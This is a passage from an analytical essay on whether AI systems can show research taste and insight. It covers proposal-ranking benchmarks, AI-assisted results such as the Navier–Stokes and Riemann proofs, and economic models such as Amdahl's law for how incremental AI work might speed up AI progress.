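Testing whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem is much harder, because there is no quick result to compare its choice with. TastyBench, which Parv Mahajan and others published in December 2025, has models rank completed papers and scores the rankings against how quickly each paper gained citations. Citation speed partly measures fame, and it undervalues highly novel papers, which tend to be cited late. A model could therefore score well by recognising fashionable work.

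*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, used researchers' opinions instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who felt confident scored one at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences 77% of the time.

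Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched them 60% of the time. The other models did no better than chance, with scores as low as about 41%. The evidence that even Fable 5 can do the task is fairly weak, because if all 19 models had been guessing independently on 92 pairs, the best would typically have scored about 60% and the worst about 40%. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

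Some of the failures may be easy to fix. Each proposal responded to a question, such as how to measure defences against a new kind of attack. The models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals responded to the same question. This fits Thomas Wolf's complaint about obedient students, though the prompt seems to be part of the problem here.

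Opus 5 roughly matched the best human attempts on four TasteVal tasks but did no better than chance on TASTE. This suggests that choosing experiments and choosing questions are separate abilities, at least in current models. Alternatively, the researchers' preferences may be a poor measure of the proposals' quality.

The difference matters for forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of the recent trend into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's settings, the share of simulations in which improving taste alone makes progress faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the ability to choose problems improves as quickly as the ability to choose experiments, and the TASTE results give little support for that.

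### When experts disagree

The researchers in TASTE initially agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Each researcher then discussed the proposals with a partner and revised the scores. When researchers were strongly confident in their revised judgements, they agreed with the other pair of researchers 68% of the time. Agreement is higher in the final test, at 77%, because the test also leaves out pairs of proposals with similar scores.

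These figures limit how well even a perfect judge could do. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

| Judgements | Agreement | Implied chance that a researcher is right |
|---|---|---|
| First impressions | 53% | 62% |
| Strong confidence after discussion | 68% | 80% |
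| Pairs in the final test | 77% | 87% |

On these assumptions, a model that always picked the better proposal would score 87% on the final test, because 13% of the preferences it has to match would be wrong. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean that it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time.

The weak point is the assumption that researchers make independent mistakes. People in a small field read many of the same papers and follow similar fashions, so they could agree on proposals that turn out to be worthless. Discussion probably corrected some misreadings, since it brought confident researchers closer to colleagues outside their own discussion. But only carrying out the proposals could reveal a mistake that everyone shared, and even then the results might not show which proposals mattered.

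Experts can also agree to some extent without being right. The researchers who compared pairs of methods each matched the majority vote about 75% of the time, but the majority was right in only 49% of cases. Their agreement was only slightly above chance, since five people tossing coins would each match their own majority 69% of the time.

If people judge proposals this poorly, AI might need less taste to replace them than the argument's second step suggests. But the people in these experiments made quick judgements from written descriptions. Researchers choosing a direction can spend weeks reading, try a small experiment and change course. The ten researchers in TASTE were also fairly early in their careers, so their disagreements are weak evidence about the few people whose taste other researchers most admire.

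### The missing insights

The argument is mainly about rare, very valuable ideas, and these tests include hardly any. If one proposal in 1,000 contained a major insight, the 50 proposals in TASTE would have only a 5% chance of including one.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when a few ideas hold most of the value, because it counts every decision equally. Under the 80/20 rule, a judge could be right about 99% of ideas, reject the top 1% and lose more than half the value. A judge who made many more mistakes on ordinary ideas but recognised the best ones would be far more useful.

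Kanke's study gives a small example of how judges can favour safer work. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Yet the AI reviewers recommended a larger study more often for proposals from two Claude models, and these proposals stayed closer to the papers. This might be reasonable, since the Claude models' experiments were more likely to pass their thresholds. But a company that followed the recommendations would put less money into non-obvious ideas.

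Jaffe and Sherburn looked directly for inventions. They had a model classify 540 of the solutions that other models had submitted by whether each tuned a standard recipe, combined published parts, changed the structure of a published part, or included a part new to the literature. They found no new parts in these solutions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

The human experts' solutions didn't include a new part either: 20% tuned a standard recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% changed the structure of one. Inventing something may be a poor way to get a high score with 40 hours of computation. If so, the test can't show whether people are better at inventing than AI, and the result is weaker evidence than it seems for the argument's third step, that current models haven't shown they can produce insights.

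## What have AI systems discovered so far?

Forty hours on one chip gives an AI system little chance to invent anything. AI systems have had much more time and computation on other problems, and the number of discoveries claimed for them grew very quickly in 2026. These claims now include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

It helps to ask who set each problem, whether a computer could check the answer, and whether the work produced a new concept, an idea that people can use on other problems. The answers to the first two questions show whether the task was well specified. A new concept would be the best evidence of insight.

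| Result | Who set the problem? | Could a computer check it? | New concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms from AlphaEvolve (2025) | Google researchers and mathematicians | Yes | None known |
| A learned rule for reinforcement learning (2025) | Google DeepMind researchers | Yes, by game scores | Possibly |
| Faster training code (2025–26) | Anthropic | Yes, by running time and correctness tests | None reported |
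| Improvements to a small language model by autoresearch (2026) | Andrej Karpathy | Yes, by loss | No |
| Ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one (April 2026) | Anthropic researchers | Yes, by a score | None that carried over to production models |
| Disproof of a geometry conjecture (May 2026) | Paul Erdős | In principle, by formal proof | A new use of known tools |
| Two machine learning studies (July 2026) | The original authors | No | No |
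| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations (September 2026) | Clay Mathematics Institute | Yes, by formal proof | Too early to say |
| An enzyme system (September 2026) | Unclear | No | Credit disputed |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Bernhard Riemann | Yes, by formal proof | Too early to say |

### AI research

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. One result was a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49.

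AlphaEvolve also produced a 23% speedup in a kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. This cut training time by only about 1%, because the kernel accounts for a small part of it.

A second Google DeepMind project from 2025 is harder to call incremental. A reinforcement learning rule determines how a program adjusts itself after it acts and receives a reward, and people normally design these rules. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues had a neural network produce the adjustments instead, and improved that network based on how well many programs using it learned to play Atari games. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on those games and also did well on games it hadn't been trained on.

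The researchers had not specified what some of the rule's predictions should mean. They later found that these predictions contained information about upcoming events that the standard quantities didn't fully capture. This is probably the closest AI has come to producing a new concept in AI research, although people chose the rule's general form and the goal.

Anthropic's training-code test is a purer example of incremental work. The speedup rose fairly steadily from 2.9 to 52 times, doubling about every two and a half months. Clark gives intermediate figures of 16.5 for November 2025 and 30 for February 2026. The speedups are measured against unmodified starting code, which leaves more to improve than code that engineers have already tuned. The human comparison, a fourfold speedup, is based on only four to eight hours of work, so it doesn't show how much a good engineer could speed up the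 code in a month.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simple program called autoresearch in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes and keeps the change if the loss falls. Karpathy reported that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and that about 20 of them helped. Together they cut the time it takes to train a model that matches GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

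That is a gain of a factor of 1.12, or about a sixth of a doubling. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the move from LSTMs to transformers gave 8.5 doublings. Most of the changes adjusted settings or corrected oversights. Still, Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand, and the improvements also worked on a model twice as deep.

In the April 2026 experiment, Anthropic's agents had more freedom. They had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The floor was the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was

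share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week. Anthropic reports that the agents recovered 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computation. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the humans' result would be 64.6% and the agents' would be 79.4%.

The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared what they found. But they had roughly ten times as long as two people working full time for a week, who put in only about 80 hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents' methods may have fit the small test too closely, which would explain why they didn't carry over to a production model.

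Agents don't always outperform human developers when the goal is fixed. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small language model that has only been pretrained and has to raise its score on a given test by training it further. According to Clark, the best agents in April 2026 reached 25 to 28%, while the versions that the models' developers released averaged 51%.

The results look worse when there is no fixed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both studies. A repeat of one study with an OpenAI model gave a similar result. This is only two cases, and the original authors may have been strict in judging someone else's answer to their own question. Even so, the agents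 failed at the part of the work that no automatic check covered, as expected if the argument is right.

### From Erdős problems to Navier–Stokes

Early in 2026, AI's record in mathematics was modest. Clark describes a project in which mathematicians used a Gemini system called Aletheia on about 700 of the problems that Paul Erdős left behind. It produced 13 solutions, one of which the team considered mildly interesting. These figures include the failures, which most announcements of single discoveries leave out.

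In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture by joining number theory to geometry. OpenAI's next major claim concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by these equations can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

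Infinite speed in a fluid needn't require infinite energy. If the fastest part of the fluid halves in width in every direction while its speed doubles, its energy halves, because energy is proportional to volume times the square of speed.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a breakdown can occur. The proof starts with a fluid at rest and drives it with a smooth outside force. A vortex then spirals inward, and its core shrinks as it spins faster. The Clay Institute states the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

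OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search was very large. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then put up to 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of nonstop work by one agent. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the Navier–Stokes work cost $6 million to $10 million.

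Another AI model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The code compiled, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that mathematicians seem to agree that the proof is correct.

Mathematicians have found the proof much harder to learn from. The manuscript runs to 166 pages, and Gómez-Serrano said it doesn't indicate which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medal winner, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Neither ruled out a new method in the proof, but nobody can use one elsewhere until someone extracts it.

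It is also unclear how independent the discovery was. OpenAI started on September 1 after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

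Even without any such help, the rumour suggested that success was possible. OpenAI tried its system on all six open Millennium problems, and it solved only Navier–Stokes. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, told NPR that mathematicians had expected that problem to be solved next. Like the near misses around the transformer, this suggests that the agents' result, though very hard, was already coming within reach of the best people.

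On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. This result is less certain than OpenAI's. Its proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

In October, OpenAI also released a large batch of other results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant ones, while other reports give 722 manuscripts. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. Lean can establish which results are correct, but mathematicians have to read them to find out which are interesting, and that takes much longer.

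### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day as the second Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627, as Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, recounts. The estimate is therefore off by 129. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x (once x is above a few thousand) is less than

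√x · ln x / 8π

which is about 550 at one million. Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which takes in a complex number and returns another. He proposed that, apart from a simple series at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every input that makes the function zero has a real part of exactly one-half. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

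Alpöge's approach descends from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the task is to count the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. In outline, his method is this:

1. Build a polynomial that equals zero at every solution.
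2. Arrange for it to vanish m times over at each one, so that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too.
3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros when repeated ones count repeatedly, so there are at most d/m solutions.

For example, if a polynomial of degree 1,100 has a zero repeated ten times at each solution, there can be at most 110 solutions. The method doesn't carry over directly to ordinary whole numbers, because they have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. Alpöge replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which serves as one more repetition.

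Alpöge chose this approach and steered the work toward a situation like a simpler one he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of the chain. It suggested √X for primes up to X, which astonished Alpöge. This fits the analogy with Stepanov's setting well, since the number of repetitions there is also typically about the square root of the size of the number system. The rest of the proof was still not easy, and Alpöge admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out.

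He published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. A Lean proof can compile and still mislead, because it might prove a different statement from the famous one, rely on an extra assumption or exploit a fault in the checker.

Volunteers tested these possibilities within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. The theorem was already stated in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics for Lean, where experts had vetted the wording. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory is sound.

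Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The verified results also include a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures about other L-functions.

Formal acceptance will take longer. The Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and that the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

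The proof may contain a new concept. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that a solution would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof Alpöge describes sounds more like a new connection, because Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old. If other mathematicians can use the same substitute for repeated zeros on different problems, they will have good reason to call it an insight.

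Understanding AI considers the proof too long and too rough for anyone to judge this yet. There are early signs that it will become easier to read. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explaining its methods, and one team compressed the 17 million lines of code to about 76,000, according to Datta.

Dividing the credit is just as hard. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, thought Alpöge played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, and few people could have steered Claude the same way. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

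A person working without AI may also have come close. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete 900-page proof on the same day, after almost 12 years of work. He used a completely different approach. TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* reports that several people have since used AI to help find possible problems in his proof.

### Other sciences

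Outside mathematics and computing, an AI's proposal usually needs a laboratory test, and the AI's contribution is harder to identify. The best-known success is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Jedlička classes it as specialised scientific AI, built for one narrowly defined task. Researchers had posed the problem decades earlier and could score predictions against shapes measured in experiments. AlphaFold's predictions have been very useful to biologists, and two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. It shows how valuable solving a well-specified task can be, though the ideas behind its design came from people.

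Google's Co-Scientist, a system of language-model agents, proposes hypotheses. In one early test, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its leading answer matched a discovery they had made but not yet published. However, the system had access to a 2023 paper in which the same group described part of the mechanism. It still had to work out the rest, but the researchers had supplied a good question and an important clue.

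Robin, an AI system from the research organisation FutureHouse, suggested that ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, might help with dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People did the laboratory work, and the drug had a promising effect on cells in a dish. Clinical trials would have to test whether it helps patients. Like Don Swanson's proposal of fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome, Robin's suggestion applies a known substance to a new problem.

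The same difficulty over credit arose in September 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have helped interpret the findings without making the original discovery. Settling this would require a record of what the researchers already knew and what they told Claude.

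### Results that strain the argument

Most of the AI research on this list fits the claim that AI does incremental work. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, Anthropic's training-code speedups and Karpathy's 20 changes all improved something that already existed, and an automatic score guided each improvement. The April agents went further by choosing their own methods, but people gave them the problem and the score. The learned rule for reinforcement learning fits the claim slightly less well, because it beat rules designed by experts and relied partly on quantities nobody had defined in advance.

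The mathematical results are much harder to reconcile with the argument. Its third step is ambiguous because it treats well-specified tasks and incremental work as nearly the same thing. The Riemann hypothesis was well specified, since everyone knew what counted as a solution and a computer could check one. But proving it wasn't incremental work in the usual sense, because nobody had a method that only needed improving.

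Someone who needs a different explanation for every new result to maintain that AI lacks insight should become less confident in that claim, even if each explanation is reasonable. They could attribute the important idea in the Riemann proof to Alpöge, for example. That wouldn't explain the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI says its agents found without seeing the pair's work, so they would have to argue instead that the problem was ready to be solved and a huge search finished it.

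Clark wrote in May that nothing as impressive as AlphaGo's move 37 had appeared in the ten years since, and took this as a weak sign against AI creativity. Six months later, Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggested that the proof might be mathematics' equivalent of move 37. Experts hadn't expected the proof so soon. In October, Tao had speculated that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

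Mathematics may be a special case, though, because a proof checker can easily reject thousands of faulty arguments, and there is no such test for ideas about training large models. Clark and Understanding AI both say that AI's success in mathematics may not extend to less formal work.

No publicly known idea from an AI system has yet changed how the field builds its models the way the transformer did. The lack of a public example is weaker evidence here than it would be in mathematics, where people publish their best results, because an AI company that had found such an idea would have good reason to keep it secret.

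## What follows from AI's skill at incremental work?

Even if no AI system has yet had an idea like the transformer, skill at incremental work could be an early sign of insight, or it could be enough to drive AI progress without insight. The argument's fourth step holds only if neither is true.

### Do abilities rise together?

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed the scores of about 100 public models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. A single factor accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in scores. If insight depends on the same factor, it should improve as these scores rise.

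But larger models trained on more text are better at almost everything, so the factor may mostly reflect how much computation went into each model, just as height and vocabulary rise together in children because both increase with age. Every test in the study also had an answer key, so the result can't show whether insight follows the same pattern.

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Its own records give this some support. On the most open-ended programming tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause by testing one setting at a time. This took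 about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. However, the success rate depends on another Claude model's judgment of which sessions succeeded. It is also harder to tell whether a research direction was good than whether the crashes have stopped.

Ryan Greenblatt made a more modest claim in an online exchange when OpenAI's o1 was still new. He expected AI to become very fast at engineering and acceptable at choosing experiments, and he saw no clear reason it would be terrible at insight. Acceptable judgement would help a lot, because people would have to step in less often.

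AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued in a 2025 debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, that it would be an odd coincidence if AI progress stopped around human level. He based this on a longer trend, estimating that GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018 and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. His opponent, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, replied that stopping there would be no coincidence, because models learn from text that people wrote. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

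He still expected progress to continue, because companies had changed their training methods twice. Pretraining limits a model to what people can write. RLHF raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and verifiable rewards raise it to what a program can check. But by the same reasoning, insight may be among the last abilities to improve, since people often fail to recognise a good research direction and no program can check one.

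### The case that they come apart

Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI can do more and more tasks, but asks why we should expect these to eventually include truly creative ones. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argues that fluent talk is good evidence of understanding in people but not in language models. Someone who talks fluently about category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, can almost certainly recognise its structures in a new setting. Developers train models on tasks that are short, easy to score and have plenty of examples, so a model may talk fluently without that understanding.

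He cares whether a mind reaches an idea itself or copies it, even if the idea isn't new to the world. He thinks a child, for example, works out what a chair is largely alone, then attaches the word to it. This distinction makes his view hard to test, because a current model's training data already describes most of the ideas anyone could ask it to reach.

Steven Byrnes believes that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he points to the human brain, a single design that invented farming, science and computers. He thinks researchers will eventually find a learning algorithm with the same power, and that training it might take no more than one consumer graphics card. Language models would help in the search only as other research tools do, such as PyTorch, which many researchers use to build neural networks. The brain shows that some algorithm can have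 insights, but not that language models can't. Byrnes says he won't defend his belief about language models in the essay.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His system would learn to predict the world in abstract terms, rather than word by word, and plan by predicting the results of its actions. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that LeCun thinks deep learning may lead to artificial general intelligence but language models won't.

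LeCun has also given a mathematical reason to doubt language models. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 0.1%, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right only about once in 22,000 attempts.

### Which predictions have been tested?

The prediction from LeCun's formula has turned out to be wrong. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens and often reach the right answer, because they can notice a mistake and correct it. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours. LeCun's broader claim, that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, is still open.

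Demski's own complaint about models is also dated. He wrote in 2025 that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a hidden logical error, and that newer versions only made the error harder to spot. The proofs that Lean accepted in 2026 can't contain such an error. They show that AI can produce long chains of valid reasoning when a program checks them, but not that it does so reliably without that check.

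Byrnes's comparison of language models with PyTorch looks weaker after Anthropic's April 2026 study, in which agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, neither of which PyTorch does. But people still chose the problem and the scoring, so Byrnes can still call the agents tools. His test of intelligence was whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help.

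Zahavy's claim that models can't make the jump to a new explanation is narrower and fits the record better. A new scientific theory from an AI would count against it much more directly than another proof would.

So far, skill at incremental work seems to predict judgement about the next experiment better than judgement about what to study. Claude has improved at choosing the next step in a research session, which people who think abilities rise together can cite as evidence. But when Anthropic's researchers tested whether models could pick the better research proposal, nearly all did no better than chance.

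### The case for brick-by-brick progress

Clark thinks AI could advance its own development even if it stayed fairly uncreative, though more slowly than it would with new ideas. He expects AI to take over the usual cycle of scaling up and fixing what breaks. Intuition helps researchers choose which settings to vary, but he notes that programs can do some of this too. An early example is neural architecture search, which tests network designs automatically.

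Anthropic makes almost the same case in an essay Clark co-wrote with Marina Favaro, so the two pieces shouldn't count as independent opinions. Anthropic also argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good taste. According to the essay, setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people spent most of their time setting the direction and Claude did the rest, each person could direct far more research.

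If setting the direction takes 5% of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, each researcher could run 20 times as many projects. That would be a large one-time gain. A faster AI would then make no difference, because researchers would already be spending all their time on directions. Progress would keep speeding up only if AI also took over some of the remaining 5% or helped people do it faster.

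Anthropic has already run into limits of this kind. When Claude began to write more code, human review became a bottleneck, and employees now have more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

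### Shares of value and shares of time

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues seem to leave much less room for incremental work. The researchers attributed 88% of efficiency gains to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which suggests that large future gains may need another new architecture. Suppose AI makes the work behind the other 12% ten times faster but doesn't help produce insights.

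If the two kinds of progress add up independently, the new rate is

0.88 + 10 × 0.12 = 2.08

so progress roughly doubles. Even this may be too optimistic. In those experiments, all the smaller improvements together gave a gain of 2.6. Ten times as many doublings over an equally long period would mean a gain of about 14,000 (2.6 multiplied by itself ten times), and there may not be enough small improvements left to find.

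The answer is very different if insights take 88% of the time and each step has to wait for the one before. The speed-up is then

1 / (0.88 + 0.12/10) = 1.12

Even if the incremental work took no time, the whole process would be only 1.14 times as fast, because the parts that haven't sped up limit the overall speed. In computing, this rule is called Amdahl's law.

But 88% is the insights' share of the value. The experiments estimate how much extra computation the field would need without an idea, not how long anyone spent looking for it, so they give no reason to think that insights also take 88% of the time. Eight people produced the transformer, and much of their work was trying variants and writing software. The next table keeps the value of insights at 88% and changes only the time they take.

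| Share of time that insights take | Speed-up if everything else is ten times faster |
|---|---|
| 88% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 12% | 4.8 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times |

In the bottom row, AI doesn't make insights any easier, but they still arrive almost seven times as often because people spend much less time on the work between them. The conclusion depends far more on how research time is split between insights and the work between them than on whether insights account for 60% or 90% of the value. Nobody seems to have measured that split for AI research.

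Crediting the whole 88% to insight is also slightly misleading. Most of the transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM appeared as companies trained larger models, which took years of engineering. An AI that did only this engineering could still get more value out of existing ideas.

### The tasks that are left

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a more general model, in which research is a set of tasks that all have to be done. If r(j) is the output of task j, progress is proportional to

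[∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

which is a kind of average over the tasks. The number θ is below zero, and the lower it is, the more the weakest tasks hold back the rest. At θ = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, the average behind Amdahl's law. Two equally important tasks that each start at 1 have an average of 1. If one of them becomes infinitely productive, the average rises only to 2.

The laboratory in this model has a fixed budget, and it can move money from tasks that become cheap to tasks that stay slow. Suppose the tasks that take up a share s of its spending become λ times as productive. At θ = −1, progress speeds up by a factor of

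1 / (1 − s(1 − 1/√λ))²

With s at 12% and λ at 10, this is 1.19, slightly higher than 1.12 because the laboratory spends some of the savings on its slower tasks. The 12% is now a share of spending, which can differ from the shares of value and time.

In this model, how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Benjamin Jones starts with a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and other non-labour inputs, then assumes that all of these inputs become infinitely productive.

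| Share of people's tasks that machines also take over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

The last figure seems to support Anthropic's argument, since setting directions may well be less than 10% of the tasks. But the model assumes that the laboratory can put all its money into the remaining human tasks at the usual wage, and that people are equally productive at every task. A company can't easily hire ten times as many people with excellent research taste. If only a few people can do the remaining tasks, the limit is much closer to the 10 given by Amdahl's law when those tasks take 10% of the time.

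The choice of θ = −1 has some support. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. But they compared teams with different members, so their estimate may not apply to machines. Jones, an economist, also notes that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better.

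He expects the largest gains in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics, and the recent proofs fit this well. AI research also needs experiments. If computing power for experiments took half of a company's research budget and AI couldn't make that half more productive, the formula would limit the speed-up to a factor of 4, however good AI became at everything else. AI could raise the limit by designing experiments that need less computation.

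### Could faster incremental work bring insights sooner?

The calculations so far assume that AI doesn't help people find insights. This is probably too pessimistic, because people often reach insights through incremental work. The Chinchilla correction came from more than 400 training runs, which agents could now set up and analyse much faster, although the runs would still need as much computation. About five years passed between Christiano's paper on learning from human comparisons and ChatGPT. If AI had cut this to two years, people would have recognised the idea's value three years earlier, even though AI had contributed nothing to the idea itself.

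Researchers would also have more time to think. Someone who spends a fifth of the week on new ideas could spend up to five times as long on them if AI did the rest of their work. The number of new ideas would probably rise by less, because researchers often have the same ideas. If it grew with the square root of the time spent, five times as much thinking would yield about 2.2 times as many ideas.

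Benson-Tilsen expects even less. He argues that many insights depend on earlier ones, so they have to come in sequence, and that adding people barely speeds this up. He also thinks many new AI researchers work along similar lines, mostly enlarging or adjusting existing ideas.

Greenblatt's opponent in the exchange thought that faster engineering might double effective research labour but not multiply it by ten, because senior researchers would still have to discuss the results and decide which ideas to commit to. Greenblatt thought engineering made up most of the labour, and pointed out that AI companies seem to want good engineers about as much as good scientists.

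Demski suggests another way for incremental work to lead to insight. An AI could help remove its own weaknesses before it matches people at everything, as long as it keeps improving at the abilities that AI research needs. A failed attempt usually uses up time and computation, but researchers can try again, so they don't need a complete theory of intelligence before they start. This makes the two questions harder to separate, because a model without insight could help build one that has it. Demski's route works only if small improvements can lead to such a model, which Byrnes denies.

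### If AI needs a new paradigm

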